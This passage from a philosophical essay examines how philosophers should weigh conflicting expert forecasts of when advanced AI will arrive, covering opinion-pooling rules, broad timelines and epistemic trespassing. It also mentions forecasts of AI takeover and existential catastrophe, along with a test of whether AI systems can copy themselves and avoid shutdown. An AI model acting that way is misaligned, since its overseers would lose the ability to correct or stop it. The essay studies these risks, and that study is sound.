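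Preemption, the view that an authority's opinion replaces one's own reasons, is harder to defend when two authorities disagree. Lackey points out that if each opinion replaces all other reasons, the listener has none left for choosing between them. She instead treats experts as advisers, like the expert witnesses called by each side in a trial, whose disagreement can help the jury by giving it more evidence. She adds that a listener who can't tell which adviser is more reliable can still tell which explains the subject better. That may help a philosopher understand the dispute, but the adviser who explains it better can still give the wrong date.

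### Would more discussion bring the forecasters together?

If forecasters disagreed only because they hadn't understood one another, a novice could look for the view they reached after a long discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes an attempt to find out whether that is why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

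The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or others in the effective altruism community had recommended most of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views.

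The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion didn't cause all of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures, three cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

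Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The one that would bring the groups closest together was whether testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents stood 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by an average of only 1.2 points.

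The groups differed much more about the long run. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for such systems to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

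The groups didn't trust the same people either. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers who work on keeping AI's goals in line with its designers' intentions would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would cut her own estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their figures at all. So the two groups didn't regard each other as peers in Elga's sense, and his view gave neither a reason to move halfway towards the other's estimate. A novice who wants to know whether they should have done so still has to decide whose judgement deserves trust.

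The study was small, it deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed, and it asked about catastrophe more than about dates. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report much the same in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, which covers the larger 2022 tournament, where discussion hardly changed either side's views. Scientists in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often abandon their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the others called the matter complicated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists about AI, also traces their disagreement mainly to different predictions and ideas about causes, and much less to moral values. A novice therefore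 shouldn't expect the forecasters to agree on a date.

### Suspending judgement or taking a side

Hardwig advised suspending belief when the best experts disagree, or admitting to having no rational basis for choosing between them. This is easier to do with a yes-or-no belief than with a credence. Suppose a philosopher tries to suspend belief by assigning a credence of 0.5 to advanced AI arriving by 2040. She has just as much reason to assign 0.5 to its arriving by 2070, but the two figures imply that it has no chance of arriving in the thirty years between. She could instead report the range of the forecasters' probabilities. But if they run from 0.02 to 0.9, the conclusion of her argument may be almost as uncertain as it was before she consulted anyone.

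A philosopher could follow the group that seems most reliable, though the reasons for preferring one are often weak. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a commenter gives two reasons, both labelled as guesses, to favour the forecasting team Samotsvety over the tournament's superforecasters: its members may have thought about the subject for longer and may know more about the technology.

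A philosopher who follows only one group also ignores her own doubts about it. Suppose one group gives a probability of 0.9, another gives 0.1, and she is 60% confident that the first has the better figure. If she adopts 0.9, she acts as if she were certain that the first group is right. Weighting each figure by her confidence in it gives 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

### Two ways to average

That calculation is a simple case of opinion pooling, which means using a rule to combine several people's probabilities into one. The most familiar rule is the linear average. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

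(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Another common rule averages odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 0.9 is odds of 9 and 0.3 is odds of about 0.43. The geometric mean of the odds o₁ to oₙ is

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and O ÷ (1 + O) turns the result back into a probability.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 that advanced AI will arrive by some date. Their linear average is 1.22 ÷ 3, or 0.41. Their odds are 9, 3/7 and 1/49. These multiply to 27/343, and the cube root of that is 3/7, so the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 0.30. (It matches the middle forecaster only because of the numbers in this example.)

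The linear average makes sense if the novice thinks one of the three has the right probability but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks all three are reading the same evidence imperfectly, and each is as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor as to understate them by that factor.

The rules treat extreme opinions differently. If the most sceptical forecaster changes his figure from 0.02 to 0.002, the linear average drops by less than one percentage point, but the geometric result falls from 0.30 to 0.17. If he says that arrival is impossible, the geometric result is zero, whatever the others think. A novice who uses the geometric rule has to believe that the difference between one chance in 50 and one in 500 reflects something the forecaster knows. On a question this hard, it may only reflect how he likes to express strong doubt.

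The linear average has a different problem, which is that the result depends on whether the novice averages before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose news comes out that is four times as likely if advanced AI will arrive by the date as if it won't. If she averages the three opinions and then takes account of the news, she gets 0.73. If each forecaster takes account of it first and she then averages, she gets 0.56. With the geometric mean she gets 0.63 either way. A defender of the linear average can reply that the news should also change how much she trusts each forecaster, since it is evidence in favour of those who expected early arrival. That would remove the discrepancy, but she would have to revise her weights whenever relevant news came out.

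Both rules give a figure within the forecasters' range. That is reasonable if the forecasters share their evidence, but too cautious if they don't. If three people all started at 0.5 and each moved to 0.8 because of independent evidence, someone with all the evidence should be at 0.98, but both rules give 0.8. The novice must also decide how much weight to give each forecaster, and whether to count two people who rely on the same model as one.

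When forecasts are close, the choice of averaging rule matters little. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of odds to combine one sceptic's 15% with an opponent's 31.5%, which gave 22.2%. The linear average would have given 23.3%. When forecasts are far apart, the choice of rule can make the answer several times larger or smaller. A philosopher who writes that she has "averaged the experts" should say which rule she used, because choosing a rule involves a judgement about the experts' errors.

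### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the correct response to lasting expert disagreement is to spread one's credence over a wide range of years. He thinks most people shouldn't be trying to find out whether early or late forecasts are right. He puts Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at the early end of the range and Erdil at the late end. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

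Ord gives two reasons for keeping a wide range of dates. First, someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that people who disagree with her see the matter more clearly, although between peers that happens half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields and bring evidence that no one person can assess well. Second, many individual forecasters have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, gives 2030 as his median year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks 2028 is the single most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

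The first reason should carry even more weight with a novice than with Ord's expert readers, since she has less basis for dismissing any forecaster. But whether disagreement should widen her distribution depends on how she pools opinions. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities form a bell curve that peaks in 2032 and another's form one that peaks in 2060, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each forecaster gives about a 1.4% chance of arrival between 2043 and 2049. A linear average of their probabilities keeps that 1.4% and produces a wide distribution with two peaks. If she instead takes the geometric mean of their odds of arrival by each year, she gets a narrow distribution around 2046, with a 73% chance of arrival between 2043 and 2049.

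Ord favours the linear approach, though he doesn't discuss the alternative. He suggests that a reasonable option is to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for AI able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs. The three distributions overlapped a good deal despite their different medians, so the choice of pooling rule would matter less for them than for the bell curves. His second reason doesn't depend on pooling, because a philosopher who followed Kokotajlo alone would still have a wide distribution.

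Adopting a broad distribution doesn't settle what probability a philosopher should give a premise about the next few years. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years, while Kokotajlo gives even odds by 2030, though for a somewhat different milestone. Both distributions are broad, and if she needs a figure for 2031, she still has to choose between them or combine them.

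The forum contributor mentioned above accepts that timelines should be broad, but he thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years. He argued that work aimed at early arrival can achieve more, because fewer people are doing it now, the conditions it must suit are easier to foresee, and early arrival is more dangerous. He also thought such work is usually more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI comes early. Ord had recommended that society hedge more against early arrival, but he thought people already working on AI risk were doing this strongly and might be overdoing it. Another reader, who also accepted broad timelines, doubted that these people were hedging well. This reader thought that too little work goes into delaying advanced AI, and that research on problems other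 than controlling AI's goals rarely considers how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

These replies are about what to do, and they barely affect Ord's view about what to believe. A person can think that AI will probably arrive after 2035 and still spend her time preparing for 2029, just as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Her preparations don't show that she expects AI to arrive early. A philosopher who defers to people who work on AI risk should therefore ask for their probabilities rather than infer them from their plans.

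### Choosing a date that most forecasters accept

How much the disagreement matters depends on the date in the philosopher's premise. If one forecaster thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and another thinks the chance is 2%, then they give probabilities of 65% and 18% that it arrives within ten years. The first is almost certain that it will arrive by 2100, and the second gives that a 78% chance. The gap between them shrinks from 47 percentage points to 22, and both think arrival by 2100 is more likely than not.

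The adversarial collaboration found much closer agreement than this. Both groups estimated the probability that "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, would exist by 2100. The table compares their medians on that question with their medians on two other questions. The last two columns apply the pooling rules to the medians.

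| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 22.5% | 11% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

On the first question, a philosopher doesn't have to decide which group to trust or how to average their forecasts, because both groups would accept the premise that AI of this kind will probably exist by 2100. The institute's 2026 panel was a little less confident, at 80%, though it answered a different question.

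Choosing a late date such as 2100 doesn't make the forecasters agree on every milestone. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey put the 50% mark for full automation of labor at 2116, so they thought it less likely than not by 2100. In the collaboration, the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some sceptics expected that some important tasks would remain that only people could do, or thought AI would need much better robots before it could gain power over the physical world. A philosopher whose argument needs AI that could take control therefore can't rely only on the agreement about powerful AI.

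The philosopher can look for the earliest date by which even the slower forecaster in the example above thinks arrival is as likely as her argument requires. If her argument requires only that arrival be more likely than not, that date is 2061, 35 years from now. If it requires a probability of 75%, the date is about 2095.

Choosing a later date makes the conclusion less urgent. An argument that AI will probably threaten humanity by 2100 could be right even if AI poses no danger before 2090, and someone who accepts it might reasonably leave most of the work to the next generation. Dung accepted this drawback when he chose 2100. A later date also shifts the disagreement to the argument's other premises. The two groups in the collaboration agreed about powerful AI by 2100, yet one thought an existential catastrophe by then was more than 150 times as likely as the other did.

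If urgency matters to her argument, she can keep an early date and give it a lower probability. Both forecasters in the example would grant at least an 18% chance of arrival within ten years, although only one thinks it likely. Ord similarly observes that people who warn that AI could transform the world within a few years and people who reply that it will more likely take ten or twenty can both be right, and on his own distribution they are. But the weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, since an 18% chance of arrival may justify precautions against a catastrophe but can't show that the catastrophe is likely.

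## Should philosophers estimate the date themselves?

A philosopher who averages forecasts, or picks a date most forecasters accept, takes the forecasters' figures as given. She could instead study the technical evidence and estimate for herself the probability that advanced AI will arrive by a given year, but she would then be judging subjects she has little training in. If she defers, though, she may let people from other fields settle questions they understand no better than she does.

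### Judging outside one's own field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) warns experts against passing judgement in fields where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and concluded that they didn't work.

Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on what he calls hybridized questions, which take evidence or skills from more than one field. To explain the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology and climatology. The arrival date of advanced AI is another such question, since it depends on machine learning, the economics of computer chips and, in Cotra's model, neuroscience. Applied to a philosopher who estimates the date, Ballantyne's argument runs as follows:

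1. She judges that advanced AI will probably arrive by 2045.
2. She knows that answering the question well takes evidence and skills from other fields.
3. She knows that she lacks enough of that evidence, or the skills to interpret it.
4. A judgement formed without them is not reliable or responsible.
5. She therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless she can show that her case is an exception.

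This reason concerns how the philosopher reached her estimate. It is grounds for giving less weight to her own study of the evidence, but it doesn't favour a later date over an earlier one.

She might reply that philosophers are good at assessing arguments and that this skill works on any subject. Ballantyne doubts this, because psychologists have found that skills often fail to transfer between subjects. In one study, researchers asked schoolchildren the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters gave a number. Skills transfer better between similar tasks. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim faster than others when experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. But even good habits of thought, such as looking for alternative explanations, require background knowledge. A philosopher who reads that a model's test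 scores have risen may not think to ask whether the test questions were in its training data.

Ballantyne allows an exception when the other field has nothing useful to offer. He ignores astrologers, for example, because he thinks their methods don't work. A philosopher could say the same of AI forecasters, who have no agreed method. This might excuse her for ignoring their dates, but it wouldn't make her own date any better. She would still need specialists to tell her about chip prices and what current models can do.

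The argument applies to the forecasters too. An AI researcher who predicts when machines could do every job is also making claims about robotics and the labour market. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. No discipline has a clear claim to this subject. If everyone who gives a date is trespassing, they should all be less confident, including the philosophers.

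Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions about fields other than their own, but he doesn't want them to stop investigating those fields. He praises the philosopher Al Mele, who learned enough neuroscience to assess scientists' claims that free will is an illusion, and he suggests that others work with specialists who can test their answers.

### Letting other fields settle philosophical questions

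In *Deferentialism*, Daly and Liggins criticise philosophers who make the opposite mistake. Deferentialism is the view that the claims of certain other disciplines can settle philosophical disputes simply because those disciplines make them. For example, mathematical fictionalists think that numbers don't exist and that "2 + 2 = 4" is useful but strictly false. A deferentialist argues that we should reject fictionalism because we should reject any philosophical theory that contradicts mathematics. The philosopher John Burgess defends this by pointing to philosophers' dismal record of trying to correct mathematics and science.

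Daly and Liggins reply that this record is weak evidence, because we can often see why the earlier arguments failed and check whether a new one has the same fault. They add that Burgess's reasoning would discredit every belief that rests on philosophical grounds. Deferentialists must also explain which disciplines deserve deference, and what to do if two conflict. And deferentialists demand more of philosophers than mathematicians demand of each other, since someone can be a great mathematician without believing in numbers.

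These objections are stronger against deference to AI forecasters. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but forecasters have no comparable standard for a date. A philosopher who defers to both AI researchers and superforecasters may have to accept two dates for the same milestone. An AI researcher can also disagree with her profession's average answer of 2047 without breaking any of its rules, so a philosopher who treats that date as settled gives it more authority than the researchers do.

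Daly and Liggins also discuss moral non-cognitivism, the view that a sentence such as "Murder is wrong" expresses an attitude instead of stating a fact. Michael Blome-Tillmann argued that linguistics refutes this view, because linguists have shown that sentences with this grammatical form make statements. Daly and Liggins answer that the linguists had only assumed this about moral sentences when they classified their examples. AI forecasts could rest on a similar assumption. Suppose a philosopher argues that nothing can reason without a living body. A survey in which most researchers expect machines to do every task wouldn't refute her if the respondents had merely assumed that she was wrong. They might have good evidence against her, but readers couldn't tell that from the dates alone.

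Daly and Liggins want philosophers to weigh evidence from every relevant field, and most of the evidence about the date isn't philosophical, so their defence of philosophy doesn't justify estimating the date by philosophical reasoning alone. Their view is compatible with Ballantyne's, because a philosopher can find a fault in a forecast without being able to produce a better one.

### Reasons to form a view

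When many people defer to the same source, they all repeat its mistakes. *Six Roles for Inclination* illustrates this with a logic team of five, which answers each problem by majority vote. Violet gets 90% of the problems right, the other four get 75% right, and their mistakes are independent. If they all vote for their own answers, the team is right about 93% of the time. If they all copy Violet, it is right 90% of the time. One player can copy her without lowering the team's accuracy, but if two do, her answer always wins.

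Suppose Ash, one of the weaker players, gets a different answer from Violet. Considering only their two answers, Ash should think there is a 75% chance that Violet is right. She can believe this and still vote for her own answer, so that the team doesn't depend on one person.

But independent votes help only if the voters are accurate enough. If the four weaker players were guessing, voting separately would reduce the team's accuracy to 65%, and they would do better to copy Violet. A philosopher can't show that her estimates of when AI will arrive are better than guesses, but no forecaster has shown that they are accurate enough to be copied like Violet.

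An independent estimate is also more useful to people who combine opinions. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives an example in which Adam has a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice and Charlie each have 0.4, so the average is 0.53. But if Beatrice first moves halfway towards Adam and reports 0.6, Charlie will calculate an average of 0.6, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

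A philosopher who knows the reasons behind a forecast can also tell when to revise it. If a forecaster expects advanced AI by 2035 because she thinks spending on compute will keep growing, a collapse in investment should lead her to expect it later. A philosopher who knows only the date has to wait for her to revise it.

A philosopher who defers must still use her own judgement to decide whose opinion to adopt. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists building the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, the person would have to know that the answer depended on physics. A philosopher choosing between AI researchers, economists and superforecasters has a similar problem, and she can't solve it without learning something about how AI develops.

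### Reasons for modesty

Lewis argues that you should give your own opinion no more weight than an equally good judge's, and less than an expert's. For equals, this is Elga's equal weight view. Lewis defends it by asking what an outsider should think. If Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is equally reliable and knows all his reasons, is only 40% confident, an outsider who knew nothing about trees should settle on 60%. Over many such disagreements, the outsider would do better by averaging than by always siding with one of them, and so would Adam. When the other person is an expert, Lewis compares your judgement to a sundial and hers to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds almost no information about the time.

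He thinks a few months of study make little difference. When economists disagree, an outsider would learn almost nothing from hearing that an enthusiastic amateur had joined one side, and the amateur should give her own opinion no more weight than the outsider would. The same is true of a philosopher who spends a summer reading about AI and decides on 2035. She also can't justify her date just by listing the experts' mistakes. Lewis would ask her, "How are you better?" The forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress, but that supports her estimate only if she would have done better.

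An estimate that seems independent may also defer to someone else's model. In Clarke's example, someone puts her own numbers into Cotra's model after 30 minutes' thought and gets a median of 2030. He approves of her wording because she admits she doesn't know whether she accepts all the model's assumptions. If she left that out, readers might think the date was entirely her own.

People who read more widely can have the same problem if someone else has chosen what they read. Suppose there are ten equally strong and independent arguments about whether advanced AI will arrive by 2040, five on each side. Each argument for early arrival doubles the odds, and each one against halves them. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 and reads all ten should still be at 0.5. But if her reading list contains only four arguments for early arrival and one against, she will reach 0.89. She may have assessed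 every argument correctly, yet she has deferred to whoever made the list. A short course of reading is especially likely to mislead her, because she won't know what it leaves out.

Worsnip describes an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who agrees with Hardwig that laypeople should suspend judgement when experts disagree. Huemer reasons that if the experts can't settle a question with the available evidence, a layperson is even less likely to. Even if a philosopher needs a credence, this argument is a good reason not to replace the forecasters' wide range of dates with a narrow range of her own.

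Lewis admits that his view seems to undermine itself, because few epistemologists accept such strong modesty and a modest person should defer to them. He makes an exception for beliefs about modesty, which he concedes is inelegant. But a philosopher doesn't need to accept his whole theory to doubt her own estimate. She only needs to recognise that she has less evidence than the specialists and no record of predicting better than they do.

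### What philosophers can check

Lewis suggests a compromise for cases where it is unclear who the experts are. You can work out for yourself how the considerations fit together, but defer on the strength of each to the people who know it best. His example is astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft needed, but they weren't experts on whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. An outsider who separated these two questions would have known to ask the rocket scientists about the second.

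A philosopher can analyse an AI forecast in the same way. Suppose a forecaster expects an automated coder in 2030 and AI that can do every cognitive task in 2035. He would have expected the second step to take ten years, but he thinks the automated coder will speed up research. If programming takes up half of researchers' time and everything else continues at the same speed, automating it completely would at most double the pace of research and reduce the ten years to five. The philosopher can check this arithmetic and see that the forecast depends on the figure of one half, but only someone who knows how AI research works can judge whether that figure is right.

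The table divides other parts of a forecast in the same way.

| Part of the forecast | What a philosopher can check | What she needs specialists for |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Whether it is the one her argument needs | How close current systems are to it |
| Compute | Whether the date follows from the projected growth | How fast compute will grow, and for how long |
| Benchmarks | Whether a high score implies the ability in the milestone's definition | Whether the test was sound and the model had seen the questions |
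| Agreement between forecasts | Whether they use a word such as "AGI" in the same sense | Whether their data and methods are any good |

Dung's view that the best models were already fairly close to human-level reasoning belongs in the right-hand column, but anyone can check what he infers from it. Ballantyne notes that spotting an inconsistency may not require trespassing, so philosophers can also point out contradictions like the one in the 2022 tournament's growth forecasts.

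The division isn't always clear. Whether a high exam score shows that a machine can reason depends partly on how machines and people solve the problems, which is a question for computer scientists and psychologists as well as philosophers. A philosopher may also think she has found a decisive objection when every specialist already knows it. Lewis describes people who take an introductory economics course and conclude that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, although economists know the argument and still disagree. Someone who objects that language models only predict text could be making a similar mistake, and should find out how AI researchers answer the objection before relying on it.

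### Reporting two credences

A philosopher who does form an estimate can report it without basing her argument on it. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) defines an independent impression as roughly what you would believe if you ignored other people's beliefs and how trustworthy they seem. You may still use their reasons, if you know them. Your all-things-considered belief also takes their opinions into account.

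*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a similar attitude and compares it to that of jurors told to disregard a video. The video may have led them to think the defendant is guilty, but they can still judge what the other evidence shows. A philosopher can likewise set aside the forecasters' expectation of AI by 2047 and ask what she makes of the technical evidence.

Suppose a philosopher's impression is that advanced AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2050, while nine forecasters give an average of 40%. If she thinks she is as reliable as each of them, her all-things-considered credence should be 43%, the average of all ten opinions. If she thinks they already know everything she does and judge that evidence better, it should be 40%. In either case, she should use her all-things-considered credence in her premise about when AI arrives. If she used 70%, her argument would rest on a probability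 she thinks is too high.

The 70% should appear beside the argument so that people combining forecasts can find it. In the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Claire Zabel thinks it is best to report both figures, and better to report only the impression than only the all-things-considered belief. That ranking makes sense for pooling opinions. But if a philosopher's argument depends on the date and she gives only one figure, it should be her all-things-considered belief.

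A philosopher who defers can still defend her own impression in print. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks that if he were made dictator, he should follow the consensus. If all economists also deferred to the consensus in their research, nobody would discover its mistakes.

Even if she separates the figures, her impression can include other people's reasons, so a biased reading list will distort it. She should therefore say what she has read as well as whom she defers to. If she hasn't studied the evidence, she has no impression worth reporting and shouldn't invent one. Clarke also suggests wording for saying that one has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to.

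## Is it enough to write "if advanced AI arrives by this date"?

A philosopher who has settled on a credence still has to word her premise about when advanced AI will arrive. She might write "if advanced AI arrives by 2040" because it seems to free her from defending a date. The table compares this wording with three others.

| Wording | What the author must defend | What the reader may conclude |
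|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI will arrive by 2040." | That it will | Whatever the other premises say follows from its arrival |
| "Forecasters expect advanced AI by 2040." | That these forecasters expect it, and mean this milestone | Only that they expect it, unless the author also shows that they are reliable |
| "If advanced AI arrives by 2040, it will threaten humanity." | The link between arrival and the threat | Nothing yet about whether there will be a threat |
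| "There is at least a 1% chance of advanced AI within a decade." | That any lower figure would be unreasonable | That the risk deserves attention, if a 1% chance of arrival is enough for that |

### Stating a date or reporting one

A flat assertion that advanced AI will arrive by 2040 is the most useful wording for an author who can defend it. Readers who accept it and the other premises must accept the conclusion, and after 2040 everyone can see whether the author was right. But many philosophers agree with Timothy Williamson that people should assert only what they know. If your friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, you can be almost certain that it will lose, but it would be odd to tell her flatly before the draw that it will. By this standard, nobody can properly make the 2040 assertion, least of all someone who relies on other people's forecasts.

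Simon said without qualification that machines would be capable of any human job within twenty years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites his mistake as a reason for caution about any particular date. It also mentions the statistician I. J. Good, who projected in 1970 that a machine about as capable as people would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. Unlike Simon, Good gave a margin of error, but it was too narrow.

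A flat assertion that advanced AI will arrive is safer without a date. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that artificial superintelligence is "just a matter of time". No year that passes without superintelligence can refute this premise, but it gives no reason to hurry, so the author adds separate claims about the next five and ten years.

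A report of what forecasters expect is easier to defend, but it can't support the argument by itself. The second premise of Dung's argument, for example, begins "if humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100". If his first premise said only that forecasters expect humanity to be capable of this, it wouldn't establish that condition. He would need a further premise, that what these forecasters expect is likely to happen, and this is the hardest part to defend.

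Reporting expert opinion can be enough for a more modest purpose. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that many experts take seriously the possibility of generally capable AI within decades. He is replying to writers who argue that such AI is impossible, so he needs to show only that the matter isn't settled. He also gives his own view, that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it, so readers don't have to guess whether he agrees with the experts he cites.

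Authors can also hedge with a word such as "plausible". Shah and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, make an "uncertain timelines assumption". They find it plausible that by 2030 there will be AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They defend this on the grounds that forecasts vary widely and predicting technology is hard. One forecast they list gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, and another gives a machine an 80% chance of passing a demanding Turing test by 2029. These are different milestones, but someone who accepted only the more sceptical forecast might still call arrival by 2030 plausible.

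"Plausible" is vague, but it is precise enough for the decision Shah and colleagues base on it. They conclude that developers need safety measures they can adopt at short notice, so they focus on methods that fit how companies train AI now. A developer could want such measures ready whether she gave arrival by 2030 a probability of 8% or 80%. But if she had to divide a budget between these measures and basic research that might take decades, she would need a more precise estimate than "plausible".

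### What a conditional leaves open

Bales assumes for most of his paper that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether people would lose power as a result. He thinks philosophers are often badly placed to judge how likely an AI takeover is, but can work out what one would involve. People might lose power by coming under the illegitimate control of AI systems, by becoming unable to build good lives for themselves, or by losing their influence over how civilisation develops.

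None of this follows just from AI systems having power. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but if they consent to it and benefit from it, they haven't lost power in any sense that should worry them. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. So a philosopher who writes a conditional premise still has a good deal to defend, but can do part of that work without forecasters.

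A philosopher who writes "if advanced AI arrives by this date" still has to rely partly on forecasters. If it arrives by 2040, developers will probably have built it with methods similar to today's, and governments will have had little time to prepare. If it arrives in 2090, the methods may be different and governments may have had longer to prepare. To say what would happen in either case, she needs a view of what the world will be like then, and she will probably get much of it from the same people who forecast the date.

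The conditional is also of little practical use by itself. A town may agree that the school will flood if the river rises four metres, but whether to build a wall depends on how often the river rises that far. Similarly, two people can agree about what advanced AI would do if it arrived by 2040, even if one thinks there is an even chance of that happening and the other thinks there is one chance in a thousand. They could reasonably disagree about whether to spend money preparing for it.

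People may need to judge how likely an event is before they prepare for it. The town would use an evacuation plan only if the river rises, but writing the plan takes time that the council could spend on something else, so someone has to think a flood likely enough to justify the effort. Other measures, such as better computer security, may be worth taking whatever happens with AI. Justifying them requires neither an arrival date nor the argument about AI.

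An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, similarly argues that abstract examples of idealised technologies can give us theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, is more cautious about the theory too. He thinks a moral philosopher may use a speculative case to test a principle only if there is reason to believe that the principle should apply in such extreme circumstances. He finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by distracting from more urgent problems. *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics* defends speculative work partly as a first step before researchers turn to practical questions. On any of these views, a philosopher who writes only "if advanced AI arrives by 2040" should not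 end her paper by telling governments what to do.

### When the "if" disappears

Writers often begin with a conditional and end with recommendations anyway. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised this habit in the ethics of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Some ethicists were then discussing whether nanotechnology would let people live for ever or connect their brains to machines. According to Nordmann, they would suggest a possible technology in the first half of a sentence and a consequence that demanded immediate attention in the second, which made a merely possible development seem inevitable. He called this foreshortening the conditional.

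One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. If scientists could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional but objects when it turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research is complicit in murder now, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Extrapolating a trend can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, patients would reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at this rate. Nordmann complains that "if present trends continue" comes to sound like a guarantee. He contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues, which led people to ask whether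 the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it. He thinks foreshortening skips such questions about the present.

Bales avoids the mistake, because he states his assumption repeatedly and says at the outset that showing radical disempowerment is likely would take more work. But in a footnote he writes that one form of domination "seems likely", given his assumption that AI systems will hold great power and won't care whether people flourish. A reader who quoted those two words without the assumption would be presenting a conditional claim as a forecast.

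Nordmann also criticises Bostrom for writing that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the possibility of such AI within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of treating two outcomes as equally likely just because neither is certain, and of shifting the burden of proof to those who doubt the technology. This seems unfair to Bostrom, who said that confidence either way was unwarranted, not that the chances were equal. Nordmann's point about the logic has also lasted better than his judgement about which futures deserve attention. He called this one incredible, but by 2023 the surveyed AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047.

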